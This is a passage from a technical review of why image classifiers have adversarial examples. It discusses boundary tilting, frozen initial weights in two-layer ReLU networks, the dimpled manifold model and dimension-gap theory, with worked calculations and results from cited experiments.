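agree at every point of the circle, where the bracket is zero. With the first score, the point (1, 0) is at distance 1 from the boundary. With the second score and k = 100, moving the point inwards by 0.01 is enough to change the prediction.

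The theorem concerns the gradient at points on the surface, and a large gradient there brings the boundary close only if the score keeps changing at that rate over a long enough distance. The theorem also does not establish whether a network of a given size can represent F, or whether training would find it. Anders and colleagues themselves expect training to leave the perpendicular part of the gradient essentially random. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, extend the argument to the internal activations of language models but are more cautious, noting that a trained network's behaviour away from the data is not arbitrary because regularization and the limits of what the network can represent both shape it.

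### Does ordinary training tilt the boundary?

In the experiments on altered models, Tanay and colleagues chose the direction and made the model sensitive to it. Even in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the faint signal predicted a class only because they had labelled the images that way. The results show that good accuracy does not rule out this kind of vulnerability, but they do not show whether ordinary training produces it.

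For linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin provide some. They measure tilt against the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer mean. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, show that for two classes of equal size, the average distance from the training inputs to the boundary is

½ · ‖m₁ − m₂‖ · cos θ,

where m₁ and m₂ are the class means and θ is the angle between the weight vectors of the two classifiers. Misclassified inputs count as negative distances. The average is largest when θ is 0 and approaches zero as θ approaches 90°.

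The 2016 paper describes training linear support vector machines on the 3s and 7s of MNIST. A support vector machine looks for a boundary with a wide margin, and stronger regularization allows more training errors in exchange for a wider one. With the strongest regularization θ was about 4°, and with the weakest it was about 83°, which reduces the average distance to roughly an eighth. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. With weaker regularization than that, the boundary tilted further to fit the last few training errors, and test error rose. Unlike the deliberate construction, this tilting reduced accuracy on new inputs.

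To see where the additional weight went, Tanay and Griffin removed the direction joining the two class means and sorted the remaining 783 principal components into 27 groups by variance. At the best regularization setting, the weight in each group was roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the data there. With too little regularization, low-variance groups dominated, much as least-squares weights in linear regression are inflated most along small-eigenvalue directions. The last five groups, where the data did not vary, received no weight because the classifier's weight vector lies in the span of the training inputs. Training a support vector machine therefore cannot produce the tilt in the first MNIST experiment, which was along an unused direction, but gradient descent can leave initial weight there.

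In a second experiment, Tanay and Griffin tested the role of overfitting more directly. They created images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black for one class and white for the other. A support vector machine learned to use the right half, and its weights matched those of the nearest centroid classifier. They then replaced 5 per cent of the images with pure noise. With regularization, θ stayed at about 3°. Without it, the classifier fitted every corrupted image, θ rose to about 87°, and barely visible perturbations changed its predictions.

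The most extreme tilt in Tanay and Griffin's experiments came from PCA whitening, a standard preprocessing step. It divides the data's coordinate along each principal component by its standard deviation, so that all components have variance 1. A moderate weight on a whitened component can then correspond to a very large weight on the original pixels. On MNIST, rounding errors had left traces of variance in components that should have had none, and whitening magnified them. The resulting classifier had a test error of 1.5 per cent, but a perturbation of length about 10⁻¹⁸ could change its prediction. They note that setting a minimum variance for rescaling would avoid the problem.

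The evidence for deep networks is much weaker. In 2016 Tanay and Griffin hypothesized that a nonlinear form of tilting, caused by overfitting, explains the adversarial examples of deep networks. They based this on the fact that the perturbations that fool overfitted linear classifiers and those that fool deep networks both look like faint high-frequency noise. *The Dimpled Manifold Model*, a later account of adversarial examples, points out that their mathematical analysis covers only the linear case.

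In their 2018 paper, Tanay and Griffin tested one prediction of the hypothesis by training LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowered the test error from 1.6 to 1.2 per cent and increased the size of the adversarial perturbations needed to fool the network. This would be expected if overfitting causes the vulnerability, but weight decay shrinks weights along all directions, and the experiment did not measure which directions mattered. Tanay and Griffin add that, in their experience, weight decay helps less as models become more nonlinear.

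*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) makes the related conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions, which would explain why perturbations against adversarially trained networks stay closer to natural images. More recently, Paiton and colleagues found that the distance to a network's decision boundary depends much more on the training method than on test accuracy. This fits the argument that accuracy does not determine the distance, but they leave the connection between adversarial directions and overfitting to future work.

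## Directions the data never uses: two-layer ReLU networks

Tanay and Griffin's experiments left open whether ordinary training makes nonlinear networks sensitive along directions that their data does not use. Melamed and colleagues prove that networks with one hidden layer are sensitive along these directions after training, because the random initial weights create the sensitivity and training leaves it in place.

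In their setting, inputs have d coordinates, but all training inputs lie in a flat subspace P of dimension d − ℓ. The ℓ directions perpendicular to P are therefore unused. The theorems allow any number of training points in any arrangement within P, each with a label of +1 or −1. The network has m neurons and computes

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ·x), where ReLU(v) = max(v, 0).

Neuron i is active on an input x if wᵢ·x is positive, and otherwise it outputs zero. The coordinates of each wᵢ start as independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, a standard choice. The output weights uᵢ are chosen at random from +1/√m and −1/√m and stay fixed. Gradient descent, on all the data or on random batches, trains the wᵢ to minimize the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yN(x))). The predicted class is the sign of N(x).

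A perturbation perpendicular to P moves an input away from every possible example of both classes, so it does not justify changing the network's prediction.

### Why the perpendicular weights never move

Each weight vector wᵢ is the sum of a part pᵢ in P and a part rᵢ perpendicular to P. As in the linear model, each update is a sum of multiples of training inputs. For an example (x, y), the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is −y · σ(−yN(x)) · uᵢ · x if neuron i is active and zero otherwise, where σ is the same S-shaped function as before. Since every training input x lies in P, training changes pᵢ and leaves rᵢ at its initial value.

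The theorems also rely on the fact that the perpendicular parts rᵢ don't influence what the network learns. For any x in P, rᵢ·x = 0, so wᵢ·x = pᵢ·x. The rᵢ therefore don't affect the network's outputs on the data, which neurons are active there, or any update, and training would have produced exactly the same pᵢ with different rᵢ. After any amount of training, the rᵢ are still independent Gaussian vectors with variance 1/d along each unused direction, and they are statistically independent of everything the network has learned.

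Both facts also hold if training changes the output weights, because those updates depend only on the pᵢ as well.

### How steep the output is away from the data

At a point x₀ in P, the gradient of N with respect to the input is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active neurons. Its perpendicular part is the sum of uᵢrᵢ over the same neurons. If k neurons are active, this is a sum of k independent Gaussian vectors, each with variance 1/(md) along every unused direction, because uᵢ² = 1/m. The sum has variance k/(md) along each of ℓ directions, which makes its squared length about kℓ/(md). Melamed and colleagues prove that the length is at least

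√(kℓ/(2md))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). The ratio k/m is the share of neurons that are active at x₀, and ℓ/d is the share of dimensions that the data does not use. The 2 allows for chance variation.

For inputs the size of an MNIST digit, d is 784. If the data fills only 32 dimensions, ℓ is 752. With half the neurons active, the bound is then 0.49 and the typical length is 0.69, and the chance of falling below the bound is less than 10⁻²⁰. Even if only half the dimensions were unused, the typical length would still be 0.5.

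Whether a slope of 0.69 is steep depends on the size of the inputs and outputs. If each coordinate of x₀ has a typical size of 1, x₀ has a length of about √784 = 28. When N(x₀) = 1, a perpendicular step of length 1.4, a twentieth of the input's length, should bring the output to zero.

### One direction for every input

The gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of x₀. Further away, some neurons switch on and others switch off, and the slope could flatten before the output reaches zero. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove separately that a perpendicular perturbation can change the prediction. Their perturbation also has the same direction for every input, namely

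v = −Σᵢ sign(uᵢ) rᵢ.

Moving an input far enough along v changes a prediction of +1 to −1, and moving it far enough along −v changes −1 to +1. Only the distance needed depends on the input. The proof for an input with N(x₀) > 0 is as follows.

1. Adding αv to the input changes the input of neuron i by α(rᵢ·v). This equals −α · sign(uᵢ)‖rᵢ‖² plus terms that involve the other neurons' perpendicular parts.
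2. The squared length ‖rᵢ‖² is about ℓ/d. The other terms add up to only about √(ℓm)/d, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If ℓ is much larger than m, the neuron's own term dominates.
3. Every neuron with a negative output weight then receives a larger input, and every neuron with a positive output weight a smaller one. Since ReLU never decreases, no neuron can raise N.
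4. The neurons with a negative output weight that were already active are certain to lower it. If there are k₋ of these, setting α = 8√m · d · N(x₀)/(ℓk₋) lowers the output by at least 2N(x₀). The network then predicts the other class with at least as much confidence as it had in the original one.

The length of this perturbation is at most

8√2 · N(x₀) · (m/k₋) · √(d/ℓ).

This proof would not work if we followed the gradient instead. The gradient includes only the active neurons, so nothing guarantees that the inactive neurons stay inactive along the way.

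Step 2 requires many more unused dimensions than neurons, and the precise condition is

ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) · log(m²d).

With d = 784 and ℓ = 752, the right-hand side is 567 for three neurons and 906 for four, so the theorem covers networks of at most three neurons. A network of 100 neurons would need about 64,000 unused dimensions. The bound on the perturbation's length is also loose. If a quarter of the neurons are active and have a negative output weight, and N(x₀) = 1, the bound allows a perturbation of length 46, which is longer than the input itself.

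Melamed and colleagues call the condition on ℓ a technical limitation of their proof, and a rough calculation supports them. At x₀, moving along v lowers the output by about (k/m)√(ℓ/d) per unit of length, whatever the network's width. In the example this is 0.49, so a step of about 2 should be enough to bring the output to zero when N(x₀) = 1. In a network of 100 neurons, such a step changes each neuron's input by about 0.2, compared with a typical value of about 1 for inputs of length 28. Few neurons would switch on or off, so the output should keep falling at about the same rate for the whole step.

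### Networks with random weights

The theorem extends earlier research on untrained networks. Several papers had proved that fully connected networks with random weights have adversarial examples at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, as Daniely (2025) recounts in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*. For an input of length 28 in 784 dimensions, that is a perturbation of length 1, up to a constant factor. Such a short perturbation is enough because the network's output and its gradient are both typically about 1 in size.

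Daniely extends the result to convolutional networks. The proof is simplest for activation functions that satisfy f(−v) = −f(v). A random first layer is equally likely to have any orientation, so the network is equally likely to give a certain output on an input and on a rotated copy of it. The output is positive on half of all rotated copies and negative on the other half. In many dimensions, almost every rotated copy lies close to any set that contains half of them, so an input of the other class is nearby. ReLU does not satisfy the condition on f, so a separate argument covers ReLU networks of fixed depth.

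Daniely's proof does not give a way to find the perturbation. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) show in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a single gradient step finds one with at least 95 per cent probability. They assume a smooth activation function, a fixed depth, and widths that do not grow too much from one layer to the next.

These results don't directly apply to trained networks, whose weights are no longer random. Melamed and colleagues partly close this gap by identifying a part of the weights that stays random. In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) find that initial randomness can also remain along directions that the data does use. In their model, the inputs vary equally in all directions, and the training data is unlimited and free of noise. They study "lazy" training,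 in which a linear approximation around the initial weights describes the network. The trained function still contains the initial function as a term, and if the initial weights are too large, this term makes the trained function sensitive as well.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reports signs of this in trained convolutional networks. The paper proves that at initialization, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates grows in proportion to √d. To test whether training changes this, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a network at each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but the gradients still grew with √d. Copying pixels adds no new variation, so at least 98 per cent of the dimensions of the largest images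 are unused. The result therefore fits the frozen-weight argument, although it does not strictly apply to convolutional networks.

During training, the gradients of the loss became smaller on the training images but larger on test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training points, networks may return to the gradient properties they had at initialization. Frozen weights alone would not explain this difference, because the enlarged training and test images lie in the same subspace. The loss gradient is small wherever a network is confident and correct, so part of the difference may reflect the network's lower confidence or accuracy on test images.

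### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

If the frozen weights cause the sensitivity, making them smaller should reduce it. Suppose that the initial weights have standard deviation β. Melamed and colleagues prove that the perpendicular gradient is then at most

β√(2kℓ/m),

again with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). For the standard β = 1/√d, this is twice their lower bound, so the two bounds together determine the gradient to within a factor of 2.

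Choosing β = 1/(d√2) reduces the perpendicular gradient to at most 1/√d, or 0.036 when d is 784. Canceling an output of 1 would then take a perpendicular step of length about 28, which is the length of the input itself. This choice makes the initial weights about 1/40 of their standard size.

Weight decay achieves the same effect during training. It adds ½λΣᵢ‖wᵢ‖² to the loss, so each step of size η also multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. Within P, the data keeps pushing the weights back up. Perpendicular to P nothing opposes the decay, and after T steps the frozen parts have shrunk to

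(1 − ηλ)^T

of their initial size. Reaching the same gradient of 0.036 requires this factor to fall to 1/√(2d), or about 1/40. With a common setting, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this takes about 73,600 steps. For 60,000 training images in batches of 128, that is 157 passes through the data. Halving the frozen parts takes about 13,900 steps, or 30 passes. Many training schedules reduce η along the way, which slows the decay in proportion, so a short run may leave much of the initial weight in place.

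Melamed and colleagues tried both remedies on small synthetic data sets, this time training all layers. One set had seven points on a line in the plane. With default initial weights, a network with 100 neurons learned a boundary that passed close to the points on either side of the line. Dividing the initial weights by three moved the boundary much further away, and so did a weight decay of 0.005. The same happened with 25 points on a plane in three dimensions and with a five-layer network. The decay was stronger than usual, since 0.005 is ten times the common value above and one three-dimensional experiment used 0.8.

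They also trained three-layer networks on two data sets in 784 dimensions. One contained random points from a 28-dimensional sphere, and the other contained MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components. For each data set, they divided the first layer's initial weights by a range of factors, then attacked 200 points with perturbations within the data's subspace, perpendicular to it, or in any direction. With smaller initial weights, the perpendicular and unrestricted attacks needed longer perturbations, while attacks within the subspace needed about the same length as before, as expected if training leaves the weights in perpendicular directions frozen. But the projection removed the slight variation of real digits along the other 752 components, so the experiment does not show how much initial weight survives training on unaltered digits.

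Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that standard initial weights keep the signal at a constant strength from layer to layer, and that much smaller weights would make it die out, leaving deep networks untrainable. Melamed and colleagues' theorem concerns only the first layer, and they reduced only that layer's weights in their 784-dimensional experiments.

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, study how initial weights affect robustness, mainly in graph neural networks that classify nodes. They report that robustness differs by up to 50 per cent between initializations. They also prove an upper bound on how far an attack can move the output, and extend it to other deep networks. The bound grows with the norm of the initial weights, and each layer contributes a factor of 2^t after t training epochs. This factor exceeds 10³⁰ after 100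 epochs, so the experiments are better evidence than this result, although a sharper version of the bound grows more slowly when the step size is small.

Neither remedy is sufficient if the optimiser itself adds weight along unused directions. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) analyses sign descent, a simplified form of Adam that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Suppose that all inputs are multiples of (2, 1) and that the label of (2, 1) is 5. Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches the weights (2, 1), which have no component along the unused direction (1, −2). From the same start, sign descent moves both weights equally and ends at (5/3, 5/3). These weights fit the data just as well but have a component of length 0.75 along the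 unused direction.

Ma and colleagues found a similar difference in real networks. On seven data sets, networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) were about as accurate as those trained with Adam or the related method RMSProp, but more robust to noise and to adversarial perturbations. They then added random noise to one band of image frequencies at a time. Noise in the lowest band reduced the accuracy of all the networks by similar amounts. High-frequency noise had almost no effect on the SGD networks, but on the CIFAR-100 photographs it greatly reduced the accuracy of the Adam and RMSProp networks. High frequencies in photographs have low variance but are not strictly unused. Random noise is also a weaker test than an attack, so these SGD networks may still be sensitive to particular high-frequency patterns.

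### Does long training remove the sensitivity?

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that the vulnerability vanishes if training runs to convergence. They rely on a theorem from Lyu and Li (2019), *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. Once the training loss is small enough, the vector of all weights converges in direction to a point that satisfies the optimality conditions for a margin problem, which is to find the smallest weights with yN(x) at least 1 on every training example. At any such point, each wᵢ is a weighted sum of training inputs, so its perpendicular part is zero.

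This is consistent with the frozen-weight argument. The rᵢ keep their initial values, but the pᵢ grow without limit, so the rᵢ make up an ever smaller share of the weights. The outputs on the data grow while the perpendicular slope stays the same, so the boundary moves away from the data.

It moves away slowly, because the logistic loss hardly pushes on examples that the network already classifies well. Write q for yN(x). The push on an example is proportional to σ(−q), which is about e^(−q) when q is large. For a single training example and a fixed set of active neurons, the output obeys

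dq/dt = c/(1 + e^q)

for some constant c, and reaching q from a start at zero takes a time of (q + e^q − 1)/c. The table applies this to the example with 784 dimensions, a perpendicular gradient of 0.69 and an input of length 28. The distances are first-order estimates.

| Output q | Loss | Perpendicular distance to the boundary | Distance as a share of input length | Training time, relative to q = 1 |
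|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.4 | 5% | 1 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 7.2 | 26% | 56 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 14 | 52% | 8,100 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 29 | 103% | 180 million |

The same slow growth appears in more general results. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that in linear logistic regression, the weight norm grows like the logarithm of the number of steps t. For networks whose output scales with the L-th power of their weights, Lyu and Li find that the norm grows like (log t)^(1/L).

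Melamed and colleagues train only the first layer, so L is 1 and the distance to the boundary grows like log t. Doubling that distance requires squaring the number of steps. If both layers train, L is 2. The outputs still grow like log t, but the output weights also grow and amplify the frozen parts, so the distance grows only like √(log t). Doubling the distance reached after 1,000 steps would then take about 10¹² steps. These rates assume a fixed step size. Lyu and Li show that raising the step size as the loss falls makes this growth much faster.

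Haldar and colleagues concede that the initial weights still matter because real training is finite, but they do not consider these weights the main cause of the vulnerability. The small synthetic experiments of Melamed and colleagues show the effect at an early stage of training, since they stopped when the smallest output on the correct side reached 0.1 or 0.3. In the simulations of Haldar and colleagues, small initial weights and weight decay improved robustness only slightly. However, the extra dimensions in that data were not truly unused, because each cluster of training points had its own small random offset there, which could lead training to put weight on them.

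## Boundaries that stay close to the data: extra dimensions and class offsets

Frozen initial weights become a smaller share of a network's weights as training continues, so they cannot by themselves keep the boundary close to the data indefinitely. According to two other accounts, training itself puts the boundary there. One describes how the boundary moves, and the other explains the sensitivity as a result of small differences between clusters of training data.

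### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) assumes that natural images lie on or near a curved surface, the image manifold, with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. It proposes that training first moves the decision boundary close to the whole manifold in a fast "clinging" phase, then bends it slightly in a slower "dimpling" phase so that it passes on the correct side of each training point.

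They illustrate this with a cube of side 1 in which all training points, red and blue, lie on a horizontal sheet at height 0.5. Suppose the network predicts blue below its boundary and red above it. Where the untrained boundary passes above the sheet, the blue points are already correct and have little effect on training, but the red points are wrong, and reducing their loss lowers the boundary. Where the boundary passes below the sheet, the blue points are wrong, and reducing their loss raises it. Training therefore draws the boundary towards the sheet, until it runs just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones.

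A vertical wall between the clusters would also separate the classes, and the prediction would then not depend on height. Shamir and colleagues argue that training favours the dimpled sheet because a score that changes steeply with height needs only shallow dimples. That steepness also means every training point is a short vertical step from the other class.

Two-layer ReLU networks with 4,000 neurons were trained on points along a line in a square and on a sheet in a cube. In both cases, the decision boundary first approached the data and then bent around the points. The gradients at the training points were nearly perpendicular to the line or sheet.

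Training can change the vertical slope even though height carries no information about the label. Every training input has a height of 0.5, so the height coordinate contributes to every gradient. If each neuron also has a bias, a trainable constant added to its weighted sum, each gradient step changes the neuron's vertical weight by half as much as it changes the bias. This is consistent with the proof by Melamed and colleagues that training does not change the perpendicular weights, because their subspace passes through the origin and a sheet at height 0.5 does not.

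The evidence for the two phases is weaker for real images. Shamir and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and tracked the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell quickly in the first few epochs, then fluctuated without falling further. As they note, it was already small before training. The curve also doesn't show whether the boundary approached from off the manifold or along it.

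Shamir and colleagues use the model to explain a puzzling experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who trained a second network only on images altered to fool a first one, labelled with the first network's wrong predictions. The second network still classified ordinary images well. In the dimple picture, the alterations move cats slightly below the sheet and images of the other class slightly above it. The second network's training set therefore contains lowered cats with the other label and raised images of the other class labelled "cat". Height predicts the label in this set, although it did not in the original one, so the second network learns that cats are higher. Its boundary again passes between the lowered cats and their original positions, and it classifies the originals correctly.

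### Attacks on and off the image manifold

To test the model on natural images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Slightly changing each number in an image's code gives the directions along the fitted surface near that image. "Off-manifold" here means perpendicular to this surface, so it includes directions along which real images vary a little.

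They then compared three versions of an iterative gradient attack, one unrestricted, one confined to the surface's directions and one to the perpendicular directions. The table gives the average length of the successful perturbations as a multiple of the unrestricted length. The fourth column gives the multiple expected if the network's gradient pointed in a random direction. A random vector in n dimensions has about √(k/n) of its length in any k of them, so for a linear score an attack confined to those k dimensions must be √(n/k) times as long.

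| Data set | Dimensions of the surface | On-manifold attack | On-manifold, random gradient | Off-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.6 | 7.0 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet (two classes) | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 1.02 |

Restricting an attack to off-manifold directions therefore barely weakens it, but a random gradient would produce much the same pattern, because nearly all directions are off the manifold. Compared with this baseline, only the CIFAR-10 network was less sensitive along the manifold, and the MNIST network was about twice as sensitive. A second measurement gave similar results. The on-manifold part of an unrestricted perturbation accounted for 8, 4 and 2 per cent of the change in score on the three data sets, while the manifold contains 2, 4 and 2 per cent of the dimensions.

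These numbers are evidence against invariance to directions perpendicular to the manifold, since an invariant network would have almost no gradient along them, and attacks confined to them would need very large perturbations. The numbers do not support the stronger claim that networks develop especially steep slopes in those directions.

The fitted surface also only roughly approximates where images lie. The average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 for MNIST, 7.9 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet, while unrestricted attacks needed to move images only about 1.0, 0.30 and 0.15. The mean squared errors in the same paper imply smaller reconstruction distances, but these still exceed the attack distances for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Real images therefore lie farther from the surface than an attack moves them, and some of the "off-manifold" directions may carry information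 about the label.

### How many dimensions image data has locally

In their paper on the dimension gap, Haldar and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension of image data, meaning the number of directions in which one can move from an image and stay within the data. They use three methods. Local principal component analysis counts the leading components within small neighbourhoods. The other two, a maximum-likelihood estimator and TwoNN, infer the dimension from the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours.

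| Data set | Input dimensions | Local PCA | Maximum likelihood | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 28 | 32 |
| ImageNet dogs and churches, 64 × 64 pixels | 12,288 | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| The same images, 320 × 320 pixels | 307,200 | 12 | 23 | 31 |

The methods disagree about whether MNIST or CIFAR-10 has the higher dimension, so the individual estimates are not very reliable. But all of them are far below the number of input dimensions, and they barely change with resolution. They are also well below 98, the number of principal components needed to capture 90 per cent of CIFAR-10's variance, as expected if the data lies near a curved surface that bends through many dimensions.

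### Cluster offsets become "volatile biases"

Haldar and colleagues' theory starts from data in k clusters, each with one label. The signal has d dimensions and the input has D, which leaves a dimension gap of g = D − d. An input from cluster r is

x = M(μᵣ + ξ) + ζᵣ + ω.

Here μᵣ is the cluster's mean signal, ξ is the variation within the cluster, and M places the signal in the larger space without changing any distances. The offset ζᵣ is a random vector, drawn once for each cluster, with variance τ² along every input direction. The term ω is small noise that differs from input to input.

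The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with input weights wⱼ, biases bⱼ and output weights vⱼ, and gradient descent trains all of them. Haldar and colleagues assume that training has converged to a solution of Lyu and Li's margin problem (the smallest weights with yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 on every example). At such a solution, the derivative of

½‖θ‖² − Σᵢ λᵢ(yᵢN(xᵢ) − 1)

with respect to every weight is zero, where θ is the list of all weights and biases. The multipliers λᵢ are zero except for examples that meet their constraint exactly. Write aᵢⱼ = 1 if neuron j is active on example i, and 0 otherwise. Setting the derivatives for neuron j to zero gives

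wⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢyᵢaᵢⱼxᵢ and bⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢyᵢaᵢⱼ.

Now let βⱼᵣ be the part of the second sum, including the factor vⱼ, that comes from cluster r. Let P be the projection onto the g directions perpendicular to the signal. It removes everything that M produces, so

bⱼ = Σᵣ βⱼᵣ and Pwⱼ = Σᵣ βⱼᵣPζᵣ + a noise term.

Without offsets or noise, Pwⱼ would be zero, as it is at convergence in Melamed and colleagues' setting. Offsets give the network nonzero weights in the extra directions, whatever its initialization.

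On an input from cluster r, these weights add about βⱼᵣ·gτ² to the neuron's weighted sum, because random offsets in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular and Pζᵣ has a squared length of about gτ². This contribution is nearly the same for every input in the cluster, so it acts much like a bias. Unlike a true bias, it changes if an adversary moves the input along the offsets. Haldar and colleagues therefore call this part of the weights "volatile biases".

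They regard these weights as dummies because they don't depend on the signal. However, each offset identifies a cluster and so predicts its label. The offsets are therefore discriminative directions in the sense of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, and sensitivity to them is consistent with the claim that networks become invariant to non-discriminative directions. The k offsets span at most k of the g extra directions. The converged weights contain only fitted noise along the rest.

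### How the required attack shrinks

One can see where the scaling comes from by reducing the data to two clusters of opposite classes, shrinking each to a single point and using a linear classifier. The widest-margin boundary then lies halfway between the points. If each mean has squared length d and the two are perpendicular, the squared distance between the points is about 2d + 2gτ². An adversary who can use only the extra directions must move a distance of

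(d + gτ²)/√(2gτ²),

or about d/√(2gτ²) when the offsets are short.

With d = 100 and offsets of length 1, this distance is 71, compared with 7.1 for an attack confined to the signal directions. If the offsets have length 10, the same as the means, both distances are 14. The shortest unrestricted attack grows from 7.1 to 10 because the offsets move the classes further apart. In this simplified case, the offsets give the adversary a second way to cross the boundary but do not make the data easier to attack overall.

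For the ReLU network, Haldar and colleagues prove that perturbations in the extra directions change the prediction with high probability at a Euclidean length of order

d/(c√(kgτ²)),

where c is the share of clusters belonging to the rarer class. The largest change to any coordinate, the sup-norm, is of order

d√(2 log(2g))/(cgτ).

The theorem assumes that the cluster means have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, that variation within clusters is at most √2·ln d, and that the noise has length at most 1. The offsets must be long enough to dominate the noise but short compared with the signal. With the constants in the proof, these conditions require the signal to have tens of millions of dimensions, even for two clusters. The theorem is therefore better evidence for how the attack scales than for the attack's size on real images.

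To keep the total length of the offsets fixed as D grows, τ² must be proportional to d/D. The Euclidean bound is then proportional to √(1 + d/g), and the sup-norm bound to √(dD·log(2g))/g. The table shows both bounds for d = 100, relative to their values at D = 200.

| Input dimensions D | Euclidean length | Largest change to a coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
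| 100,000 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

The attack's Euclidean length soon levels off, while the change per coordinate keeps shrinking, as it did for Suggala and colleagues' linear classifier. Haldar and colleagues' Euclidean bound for attacks within the signal directions is of the same order, and slightly smaller in the limit. The theorem therefore does not show that the extra directions are more vulnerable than the signal directions when attacks are measured by Euclidean length.

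### Experiments that vary the input dimension

Haldar and colleagues tested the scaling on simulated clusters with a 100-dimensional signal, using 1,000 examples and a 2,000-neuron network. For each D, they searched for the attack strength that reduced test accuracy to 10 per cent. The Euclidean length required in the extra directions followed the predicted trend, and unrestricted attacks used the signal directions less as D grew. When they fixed D at 2,000 and increased d, the network became more robust.

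They also added a grey border to MNIST digits. A border P pixels wide adds 4P² + 112P dimensions without changing the distance between any two images. As the border grew, shorter Euclidean perturbations were enough to fool a small convolutional network, until the length levelled off. The network also became less robust to sup-norm attacks, as did one trained on bordered images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures.

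The levelling off matches the theory, but the border is identical in every image, so it contains no cluster offsets. These experiments therefore support a link between extra dimensions and vulnerability, but do not show that volatile biases cause it. Initial weights on the border pixels may also contribute.

Haldar and colleagues trained networks on photographs of dogs and churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. All reached about 99 per cent accuracy, but those trained at higher resolution were more vulnerable to sup-norm attacks. A fixed limit per pixel allows a perturbation five times longer at 320 pixels than at 64, so this result alone does not show that the boundary moved closer to the data in Euclidean distance.

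*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, allows that comparison. It trained 192 networks on images scaled down from high-resolution originals to between 64 and 400 pixels per side. The networks identified vegetable seeds, types of food, or the AI system that had generated an image. They covered four architectures, each with ordinary training and with three defences. For each network, the study measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly.

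The table gives results for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions. The Euclidean lengths are calculated by multiplying the mean squared change by the number of pixel values and taking the square root.

| Task | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | Length, 64 pixels | Length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.00067 | 0.000043 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
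| Food | 0.00032 | 0.000057 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Image generators | 0.000071 | 0.0000031 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change per pixel fell on every task, in line with Haldar and colleagues' sup-norm result. The total length of the perturbations increased, but by less than the length of the images, which grew by a factor of 6.25. Relative to the images, the perturbations became 2.4 to 4.8 times shorter. For an undefended ResNet-50 that identified image generators, even the absolute length fell, from 0.29 to 0.16.

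The dimension gap does not predict this continued decline. If images have an intrinsic dimension of about 30, then √(1 + d/g) is already within about 0.1 per cent of its limit at 64 pixels per side, so the Euclidean bound relative to image size should hardly change at higher resolutions. The decline does not refute the theorem, which gives only upper bounds, but something else probably contributes. One candidate is the detail that larger images have and their smaller copies lack. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits for a linear classifier, which added no detail, the required perturbation grew almost in proportion to image size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found the steepest decline for image generators, and suggest that high dimension does more harm where classification depends on weak cues.

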